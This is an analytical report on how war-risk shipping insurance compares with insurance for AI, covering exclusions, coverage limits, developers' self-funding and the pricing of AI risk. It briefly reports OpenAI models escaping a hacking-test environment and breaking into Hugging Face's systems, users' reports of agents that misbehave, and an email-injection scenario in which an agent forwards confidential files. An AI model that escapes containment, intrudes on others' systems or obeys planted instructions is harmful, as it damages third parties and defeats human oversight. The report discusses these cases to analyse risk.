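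The comparison with the 1980s does not support the insurers' critics either. Green puts the typical war rate in that decade at about 5%, and an American Club executive told Lin it was 5% to 7.5%. Both are higher than the 2% to 3% of March 2026, so price alone cannot explain why ships kept sailing in the 1980s and stopped in 2026. The violence was also not clearly milder in 2026. Iraq attacked 283 vessels and Iran 168 over eight years, an average of about one a week. In the first week of the 2026 war, attackers targeted more than ten, using drones and missiles that naval escorts may be less able to stop.

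*Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) uses ship tracks, canal revenues and other records from nine disruptions between 1967 and 2024 to estimate how much traffic continued through a disrupted passage. The estimate is 40% to 55% of normal for oil and gas traffic under attack, and 5% to 15% for container traffic. Container lines and tanker owners both depend on the war-risk market, so a general withdrawal by underwriters could not by itself explain the difference. However, the estimates don't separate ships that stayed away out of fear from ships that could not get insurance. Separating them would require insurance quotes and refusals for individual voyages, and a comparison of owners who faced the same danger but had different access to cover.

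On balance, the evidence indicates that danger alone was enough to keep most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. This doesn't show that insurers were powerless. Most owners need insurance to sail, but an insurer's decision hardly matters when the owner is already unwilling to go. An insurer's power can be seen only when the operator wants to go ahead. That case matters most for AI, because a developer that puts mainly other people at risk has less reason than a shipowner to stop voluntarily.

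### State insurance in the world wars

Governments have long feared that a lack of insurance would keep willing shipowners in port. When Britain entered the First World War on 4 August 1914, the government took on 80% of the war losses of ships in approved mutual clubs. A new state office insured cargoes at a flat five guineas (£5.25) per £100, and cut this to two guineas within weeks. In return, ships in the scheme had to follow the Admiralty's routing instructions. The United States was still neutral, but an act of 2 September created a Treasury bureau to insure American ships and cargoes when owners couldn't get adequate cover on reasonable terms. Congress gave the bureau $5 million for losses.

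Both countries insured merchant shipping again in the Second World War, when German submarines sank more than 2,500 merchant ships. Trade continued despite losses that private underwriters could not have covered. It is hard to tell how much insurance contributed to this, because governments also organised convoys and requisitioned ships, which left many owners no choice about sailing.

The schemes are better evidence of the state's power to override the market. A government willing to bear the losses can replace private insurers within days and then set its own conditions, as the Admiralty did. Shipowners had little reason to evade a scheme that was cheaper than the alternatives. In 2026 the DFC had more financial backing than the British office did in 1914, but it made its cover conditional on naval protection that did not arrive.

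### Airlines after 11 September 2001

Aviation provides a clearer case, because the airlines wanted to fly. On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks, aviation insurers gave seven days' notice that they would cancel airlines' war and terrorism cover for harm to people and property on the ground. They offered replacement cover limited to $50 million, for a surcharge of $1.25 per passenger. Large airlines had often carried $1 billion or more. Their lenders and the companies that leased them aircraft insisted on far more than $50 million, and airlines warned that they would have to ground their fleets.

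Governments acted before the notice ran out. On 22 September President Bush signed a law that let the federal government insure airlines against these claims. It also allowed officials to cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million for terrorist acts during the next 180 days. European governments offered their own guarantees within days. The American programme began as an emergency measure, but Congress kept extending it until December 2014.

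In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that the collapse of terrorism insurance "grounded aviation after 9/11". The dates don't support this for the United States. The government closed the country's airspace on 11 September and began to let airlines fly again on 13 September, four days before the insurers gave notice that they would cancel cover. Most of the surviving airlines were flying when the cancellation was due to take effect.

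The episode is valuable because flying was no more dangerous the day after the deadline than the day before. Only the insurance was about to change, and both airlines and governments expected that change to ground the planes. The state stepped in first, so their expectation was never tested. Airlines had no obvious way to evade the insurance requirement, because the owners of their aircraft could check the policies. But insurers' power over airlines lasted only about a week, because no government was willing to let air travel stop.

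### The Black Sea grain corridor

Insurers cancelled some war cover for the Black Sea after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian warships and sea mines had already made Ukraine's ports almost unusable. On 22 July Russia and Ukraine agreed, through the United Nations and Turkey, to let inspected grain ships use a corridor. Within a week the broker Marsh and the Lloyd's insurer Ascot had launched cargo cover of up to $50 million a voyage. The first ship left Odesa on 1 August, and the corridor carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food before Russia abandoned the agreement in July 2023.

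London insurers can fairly say, as Schuler's article does, that insurance enabled these voyages. But Russia had first promised not to attack the route, which made it much safer to insure, and underwriters provided cover within days of that promise.

In August 2023, after its forces had pushed the Russian fleet back, Ukraine opened a shipping corridor along the western coast of the Black Sea without Russia's consent. Dozens of ships used it before Ukraine and Marsh announced a new insurance scheme, called Unity, in November. Unity covered each ship for up to $50 million and its liabilities for up to another $50 million. Ukrainian state banks backed the scheme with letters of credit, so underwriters could charge less.

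Unity therefore made an existing trade cheaper and easier to expand, but did not start it. Unity also shows that a state does not have to replace private insurers altogether. Ukraine took on part of the risk and left Lloyd's underwriters to assess ships, issue policies and pay claims. Evasion played little part because shipowners could get the cover they needed from the ordinary market.

### The Russian oil price cap

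In December 2022, Western governments used insurers to influence a trade that was physically safe. From 5 December, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from insuring or shipping seaborne Russian crude sold to other countries, unless the price was $60 a barrel or less. They wanted the oil to keep flowing but to earn Russia less money. The International Group's clubs insured most of the world's fleet, so a buyer who paid more than $60 would have to find a ship insured elsewhere.

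A government with authority over reinsurers can influence an insurer in another country. By June 2026 the American cap was still $60, while the European Union, Britain and Canada had lowered theirs to $44.10. The American Club could have applied the higher cap, but an executive told Lin that it follows the British and European rules because it buys reinsurance in those markets.

Doubts about cover did stop some ships at first. In early December 2022, Turkey demanded letters from insurers confirming that tankers would be covered in all circumstances while passing through its straits. Western clubs refused because they could not legally pay claims for a ship that had broken sanctions. More than 20 tankers waited for days, most of them carrying oil from Kazakhstan, to which the cap did not apply. The waters were no more dangerous than before, so the ships stopped because of insurance. But it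 took a state that controlled the passage and checked the paperwork to stop them.

Russia's exporters and their buyers soon got around the insurers by assembling a shadow fleet of mostly old tankers, often with obscure owners, and insuring them with Russian companies or little-known firms elsewhere. By 2024 these ships carried most of Russia's seaborne crude, and Russian oil had sold above the cap of $60 a barrel for much of the previous year. Western insurers also had trouble policing the trade they still insured, because they did not see the sales contracts and relied largely on written assurances from policyholders that the price was within the cap.

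Governments responded by acting directly against the ships and their new insurers. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie, two Russian insurers that had covered such tankers. Evasion forced Russia to pay for older ships and longer supply chains, and made the trade more dangerous for others. If one of these tankers spills its cargo, the owner may have no other assets and the insurer may be unable or unwilling to pay the coastal state.

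## Who insures AI now, and who has to be insured

Unlike most shipowners near the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, AI companies and their customers want to go ahead with deployment, so losing insurance could in principle change what they do. But it can have that effect only if they already have insurance and someone objects when they lose it.

At the end of 2026, most American businesses that use AI probably have some insurance for it, often without asking for it. Many insurers have prepared to remove that cover at renewal. A few specialists sell replacement policies with low limits, and the largest developers pay for most of their losses themselves.

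### Older policies that may pay for AI losses

A business usually buys its liability insurance as several policies, and the kind of harm determines which one pays. Trout describes three that matter for AI developers. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries to people, damage to property, and wrongs such as defamation that insurers call personal and advertising injury. It might pay if a manufacturer built an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) into a machine and the agent hurt somebody. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a supplier whose faulty work costs a client money, for example because the supplier's agent gave wrong information or put a bug in the client's software. Cyber insurance mainly covers computer break-ins and data leaks, and only some policies would cover a developer whose careless work made another company's breach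 worse.

Directors' and officers' insurance covers managers when shareholders or others sue them personally. Shareholders might sue if a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

One agent could lead to claims under all four policies. Suppose a software firm sells a bank an agent that miscalculates interest, falsely accuses a customer of fraud and exposes account details to thieves. The bank's lost money would fall under errors and omissions insurance, the accusation under general liability, and the theft under cyber. If the software firm's share price then collapses and its shareholders sue the board, the directors would claim on their own policy.

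Most of these policies don't mention AI. An older policy may still cover AI losses if its wording neither includes nor excludes them, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gains when businesses distrust their old policies. But according to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re has also concluded that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

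A policy's silence about AI often helps the policyholder. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, including copyright violations and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Still, a business that has to sue its insurer gets its money late, if at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that silent wording could leave claims in dispute across cyber, errors and omissions and other policies. CSIS notes that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

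It is easy to exaggerate how much these policies leave out. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, published a table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 offer cover, nine offer limited cover and 90 offer none, which CSIS treats as a sign that insurers are retreating. But a business needs only one policy to pay for a loss, and an employment policy isn't meant to pay for a stolen database. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one policy, 98 combinations would still offer none, more than the 90 in the real table. It is more worrying that certain AI risks have no cover under any of the eight policies.

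Silent coverage under old policies is also of little use in a catastrophe and mostly covers everyday accidents. Trout thinks these policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wordings for American insurers. In July 2025 it published three versions of a generative AI exclusion, which insurers could attach to general liability policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

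The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. These are the main kinds of harm that a general liability policy covers. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so an insurer worried about defamation by chatbots can use it and still cover bodily injury and property damage. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work, which a builder relies on after finishing a job.

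All three forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Trout and colleagues find this workable for an exclusion, but object that it does not distinguish programs that only answer questions from agents that make plans and act on them. An insurer using one of these forms therefore cannot exclude agents while still covering the simpler programs. Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

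The forms are broad mainly because of the words "arising out of". If a contractor uses AI only for one cost estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, according to Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives an example from the law firm Reed Smith, in which a company uses AI to investigate workplace accidents and the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury. Businesses now also use AI to draft marketing materials and screen job applicants, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). An insurer may therefore be able to find some use of AI behind many ordinary claims.

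The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with its "absolute" exclusion, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025. It bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates AI. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy sues a bakery and alleges that its chatbot took the order, when an employee did. To deny cover under the Verisk form, an insurer would have to connect the injury to AI, but CSIS points out that the allegation is enough under Berkley's wording. A claimant who wants the insurer to pay therefore has a reason to keep AI out of the complaint, so courts may learn less about the harm AI does.

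John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn their living finding cover, so they have reason to dislike exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, defended exclusions, telling Jergler that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand might refuse to insure the customer at all.

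### How widely insurers use them

Trades Coverage searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025. Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

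These are filings with state regulators, not policies, so the count doesn't support Rosanes's headline about "thousands of CGL policies". An insurer that files the same exclusion for two products in 49 states adds 98 records to the count, even if no customer has lost cover yet. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April.

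Some insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed, and AIG said it had no plans to apply its own. In July Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting the Verisk forms, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that this would stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, and that others would cover AI for an extra premium. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

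Verisk's forms work somewhat like the Joint War Committee's list of dangerous waters. They bind nobody until an insurer adopts them, but they make it easy for competitors to act alike. They work more slowly than the list, because an AI exclusion usually takes effect at the annual renewal, while a war underwriter can cancel cover within days. They also distinguish less finely between risks, since the broadest form applies equally to a hospital's diagnostic assistant and a plumber's invoice-writing tool.

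### Policies written for AI

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and sets out what the insurer will pay. Products differ mainly in what triggers a payment. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI tool, and the policy pays if the tool does worse. If a mortgage lender insured a screening tool at an agreed error rate of 2% and the tool got 3% of applications wrong, the lender could claim even if no applicant had sued.

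In January 2026, Testudo launched a policy that covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. The policy is "claims-made", so coverage depends on when the claim is made rather than when the harm occurred. This protects the insurer from lawsuits that arrive years after the policy has ended. Armilla sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that cover underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and breaches of regulation.

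Other insurers add AI to policies they already sell. In June 2026 CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. Since October 2024 AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy that covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the European Union's AI Act. Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models can use it. That excludes the far larger number of businesses that only subscribe to a tool like ChatGPT, as a law firm might.

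Coverage limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, so even the maximum from both would not cover the $110 million defamation claim against Google. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate users will need 10 to 100 times as much cover as these policies provide. They describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, but believe cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing.

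Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. Such a policy would cover a business that set up its AI system badly, but not one whose supplier's model generated false information. Without detailed technical logs, it is often impossible to tell which problem caused a loss.

Sellers of affirmative cover do ask for safeguards. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it. Beazley requires customers to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI as a condition of cover. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and companies that want certification must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. These price-and-conditions methods, described in the first section, could make deployments safer, but they reach only companies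 that choose to buy such policies. Rosanes wrote in August that contractors cannot buy a replacement in the standard market, where insurers file their wordings with state regulators. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, separate cyber insurance was already on sale.

### How the largest developers pay for harm

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although the figure is disputed. Even if the figure is right, the insurance would cover only a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright deal. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. By contrast, CSIS notes that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for familiar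 risks such as property damage.

Anthropic paid for much of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. CSIS describes the money as coming from the company's own balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. The settlement did not stop Anthropic from deploying its models. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it takes in the amount of the settlement in about eight days.

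In October Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public sale of shares, which has to warn investors about risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also says that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) adds that no single insurer may have enough capacity. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic was still telling investors that it planned to keep deploying its models without enough insurance for the worst case.

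Anthropic can afford to cover its own losses, at least short of the worst ones. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November it sold a further $81 billion of shares.

Trout estimates that private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion of liability and property cover to one company. He bases this on the largest policies he could find, which cover businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators. Some of these businesses hold several policies at once. Insurers know those industries much better than they know AI, so the practical limit for an AI developer is lower, as OpenAI's $300 million of cover suggests.

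In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill would very plausibly bankrupt the smaller AI start-ups, though Anthropic might escape by raising more money. Anthropic could now pay such a bill more than six times over with the money it had in October. However, it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a $20 billion loss might frighten the investors it needs. Even so, insurance matters most to a company facing a loss that would ruin it but that an insurer could bear. Anthropic now faces few such losses, because it can pay for most of what insurers could cover, and any loss that would bankrupt it would be too large for them.

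OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captive insurers, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks. CSIS calls a captive a partition of the company's balance sheet, because the same owner still bears the loss. Outside insurers keep some influence if the captive buys reinsurance from them, since a reinsurer can set conditions, but a developer that dislikes the conditions can forgo reinsurance and keep the whole risk.

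The exception may be insurance for directors. According to Sellers, Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that its directors' and officers' cover is becoming more expensive. A company's money does not always protect directors whom shareholders sue personally, and good candidates may refuse to join a board without insurance. A developer that doesn't otherwise need insurers could therefore listen to the underwriters of this cover. But those underwriters would mostly be protecting themselves from shareholders' claims, and a model can seriously harm people outside the company without costing shareholders much.

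### Who can insist on insurance

A shipowner needs war cover because a bank, a charterer or a port will make it hard to operate without it. AI companies face some of the same pressures, mostly in weaker form.

Business customers are the closest equivalent to charterers. CSIS writes that companies routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they are insured, and Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large companies. But if a contract requires only a general liability policy, a vendor can meet that requirement even when its insurer has added the Verisk exclusion for AI. In shipping, the bank specifically requires war cover, so a hull policy that excludes war is not enough. AI exclusions will restrict deployments much more if customers start to require AI cover specifically.

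In late 2023 Microsoft promised to defend customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors have bought insurance to make their own promises as credible. A vendor that needs insurance to win a large contract must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. This is the clearest example of insurers setting conditions on AI deployment, but the account comes from two founders of AIUC and a consultant to it, and they name no vendor that changed its product.

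Large developers don't need an insurer's backing for such promises because customers trust their ability to pay. They also have the bargaining power to promise very little else. Only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and owes a patient $5 million after relying on a wrong answer could therefore recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Anthropic, however, has given some customers indemnities (promises to pay for others' losses) with no upper limit, according to Sellers, who cites its prospectus.

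Lenders are less useful for enforcing insurance requirements on AI companies than on shipowners. A bank that lends against a data centre will want the building insured against fire, but dangerous advice from a model doesn't destroy the building the way a sinking destroys a tanker, so the bank can still repossess it. The bank would care about liability only if a judgment threatened the borrower's ability to repay. Anthropic also has so much of its own money that it can do without a lender that makes unwelcome demands.

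Cloud hosts could require insurance, as ports do. According to CSIS, Western sanctions in 2012 kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil terminals require. AI developers and their customers depend on a few companies that run large data centres, and those companies could refuse to run uninsured models. A host can switch off a customer faster than a port can turn away a ship. But hosts profit from each model they run, and one that refused Anthropic would give up a share of that $800 billion in computing contracts. Terminals lose little by rejecting one tanker, because another can usually take the cargo.

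Public buyers, such as a health service or a defence ministry, could require AI insurance in their tenders. The requirement would apply to every company that wanted the contract, but not to its sales to other customers. Only legislatures can require insurance for all deployments, including free services and models a company uses internally. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

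Insurance requirements in contracts also don't protect people outside those contracts. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not require proof of insurance. A port checks a tanker's insurance partly to protect people on the coast who have no dealings with the owner. Nobody had a comparable role in OpenAI's test, and because it took place before deployment, customers and insurers had no deployment to stop.

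These pressures fall very differently on the three kinds of company.

| Company | Who may insist on cover | What it can do without an insurer | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI vendor | Large business customers | Little, as its own promises carry less weight | Could lose major contracts |
| Business that uses AI | Its customers, and its own fear of a large claim | Carry the risk, or restrict how it uses AI | Depends on its size and the use |
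| Frontier developer | Few outsiders, unless the law changes | Pay from its own funds or use a captive | Small |

Small vendors are the most like shipowners, but a start-up with few assets risks little more than its investors' money. Without insurance, it could still sell to consumers and small firms that don't ask about coverage.

Businesses that use AI vary most in how much they need insurance. They are often the easiest to sue, because they deal with the patient, borrower or job applicant who suffers the harm, and the developer's terms usually leave them to pay most of the cost. CSIS cites Mobley v. Workday, a class action alleging discrimination by an algorithm, as a test of what happens when the defendant is not the model's developer. A large bank can absorb such a claim or negotiate better insurance, but a clinic with ten doctors can do neither. The clinic therefore has good reason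 to give up an AI tool that its insurer excludes, if it knows about the exclusion.

So outside insurers have the least power over the companies that build the most capable models. They could still affect those companies indirectly, by making customers more reluctant to buy. If thousands of clinics and law firms refused to use AI agents without insurance, developers would lose revenue and might offer safer products or better terms. Developers would then have more reason to fix the failures their customers get sued for, but much less reason to prevent disasters that mainly hurt other people.

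### Whether missing cover has stopped anything

More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers the Geneva Association surveyed in six countries saw a need for insurance tailored to AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

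Neither survey identifies a deployment that a company cancelled, delayed or redesigned because it could not get insurance. People who want insurance may still deploy AI without it. The leaders who slowed down said they feared errors, and they might have been just as cautious with full cover. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of danger on shipowners at Hormuz from the effect of losing insurance, because both came at the same time. CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow adoption once insurers apply them widely, but large developers have meanwhile kept deploying new models with little insurance.

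The 2027 renewals could provide better evidence. Some insurers will add exclusions, in different months, and others won't, so similar businesses using the same AI tools will lose cover at different times or not at all. If those that lose it drop the tools more often than the rest, insurance will be the likely cause, though businesses would have to notice the exclusion before they could respond to it.

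## Sorting AI deployments by risk with little loss data

An insurer that can't tell a dangerous AI deployment from a harmless one has to treat them alike. It can refuse to cover either, as insurers using the broadest exclusions do, or charge the same price for both. Either way, it gives companies no incentive to choose the safer deployment. To influence which systems are deployed, underwriters have to sort them by risk before many claims have come in.

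### What an underwriter would have to know

Insurers need to know how a customer uses a model as well as which model it is. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it migrates a software company's live systems, and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. When they simulated an insurer charging one flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The amounts depend on losses the researchers assumed, but any flat price overcharges low-risk customers and undercharges high-risk ones. This gives careful customers a reason to leave and risky ones a reason to stay, which insurers call adverse selection.

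Trout and colleagues list questions that would help an underwriter sort customers by risk. The underwriter would ask whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them, how often a person checks its work, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. Other questions cover who in the company is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, read private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An email assistant that does all three could read a malicious message and forward confidential files to its sender. An underwriter can check an agent's permissions for this combination without any claims history.

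The sector matters because a wrong figure in financial advice usually costs more than one in a shop's stock list. The amount of use also matters, because a company that summarises a few documents a week has far less exposure than one whose agents answer every customer.

Most of these questions are easier for deployers to answer than for frontier developers. A bank can describe what its agent does, but a developer sells a general-purpose model, and its customers choose the tools, the task and the safeguards. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. They think insurers can price an agent only if it has a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable tasks.

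### Why past claims are little help

AI agents often fail silently, according to Trout and colleagues. The agent keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results, so people may not notice the loss or connect it to the agent. Companies that do notice have little reason to publicise it. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, often long after the event, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost.

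Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. An underwriter can't set a price from this, because nobody has verified the reports, the harm ratings are in words instead of dollars, and nobody knows how many tasks went well over the same period. The rate of severe cases would be about one in 8,000 if they came from a million tasks, and one in 8 million if they came from a billion.

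Serious cases are scarce even where people have kept records for years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, and rates 96% of them negligible or minor and only three "substantial". Liability insurers lose most of their money on rare, serious cases, so they could learn little about their likely losses from even thousands of minor collisions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents, including forecasting their frequency, as still nascent.

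Claims data also goes out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks an agent can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, and the customer may also have given them new tools.

Incidents may become rarer relative to use while the danger grows. AIUC estimates that recorded incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst claims went from one over an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer that set premiums by frequency alone would have cut them while the largest claims were growing.

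### Twelve years without a catastrophe

Suppose three frontier developers have each deployed models for four years, and no model has caused an accident that cost other people $1 billion. That makes 12 developer-years without a catastrophe. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement doesn't count because it arose from training data, not from anything a deployed model did.

If each developer has the same chance p of a catastrophe each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 12 clean years is (1 − p)^12. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

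(1 − p)^12 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.221

So the record gives good reason to reject only annual chances of a catastrophe above about 22%. The next table shows what lower chances would mean for an insurer that sold one developer a policy with a $1 billion limit, assuming any catastrophe exhausted it.

| Annual chance of a catastrophe | Chance of 12 clean developer-years | Expected loss per year |
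|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | $1 million |
| 1% | 88.6% | $10 million |
| 5% | 54.0% | $50 million |
| 22.1% | 5.0% | $221 million |

A fair premium for the 1% risk would be about a hundred times that for the 0.01% risk, but both would very probably produce no losses. Insurers therefore can't use the loss data to set the price or to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

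Waiting would not help much, because lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 298 clean developer-years, or roughly a century for three developers. The calculation also holds only if today's models are as dangerous as those of four years ago. If only the latest year is relevant, there are three developer-years of data, and the upper bound rises to 63%.

An underwriter can combine the record with their own judgement, but the result then depends almost entirely on the judgement. A simple Bayesian calculation treats the underwriter's starting estimate as if it were earlier experience. An underwriter who starts at one catastrophe in 1,000 developer-years moves to one in 1,012 after 12 developer-years without a catastrophe, while another who starts at one in 50 moves to one in 62. Their expected losses on the $1 billion policy are about $1 million and $16 million.

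### Tests, audits and usage records

Trout and colleagues propose using tests as "quasi-actuarial data". An actuarial table records how often things went wrong in the past, while a tester simulates a deployment many times and counts the current system's failures. The tester can run as many trials as the insurer will pay for. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300,000 simulated conversations without a failure would lower the bound to one in 100,000. That is feasible for a customer-service agent, but nobody can simulate a bioterrorist attack realistically enough to count how often it succeeds.

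The proposal combines several kinds of test. Benchmarks use the same questions for every model, which makes models easy to compare but reveals little about any one deployment. Performance evaluations test a particular system on the work it will do, for example by measuring how often a legal assistant invents cases. Red teamers attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. In chaos testing, engineers corrupt one part, such as the output of one agent in a team, and see whether the rest of the system contains the damage.

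An audit against a published standard can supply some of this evidence, but standards differ greatly in what they require. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires specific technical safeguards against them and relies on outside evaluators for its certification tests. Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

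Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that test results aren't independent when the evaluator also sells the insurance. An insurer has a reason to test honestly, since it pays if a bad system passes. But Proeve says that Beazley is the insurer on the policies AIUC arranges. AIUC could therefore gain from certifying a customer while Beazley pays most of the claims.

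Without tests, underwriters depend on what customers tell them. Proeve says applicants for cyber insurance used to tick "yes" when asked about multi-factor authentication, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began checking after the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021. Cyber insurers can now scan a company from outside for open ports and malware infections, but Proeve doubts this would work for AI, because examining a company's public chatbot wouldn't show which payments its internal agent can approve.

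Trout and colleagues offer cyber insurers' results as evidence that careful selection works. In 2020, the share of premiums that went to claims was 74 percentage points lower at the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers than at the worst. But the comparison ranks insurers by that share, so luck alone would produce a gap even if every insurer were equally skilled. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers came out ahead year after year.

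Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database of incidents, recording the model, the type of deployment, the cause and the estimated loss. Their precedent is a project in which American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims files and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and drugs probably contributed too.

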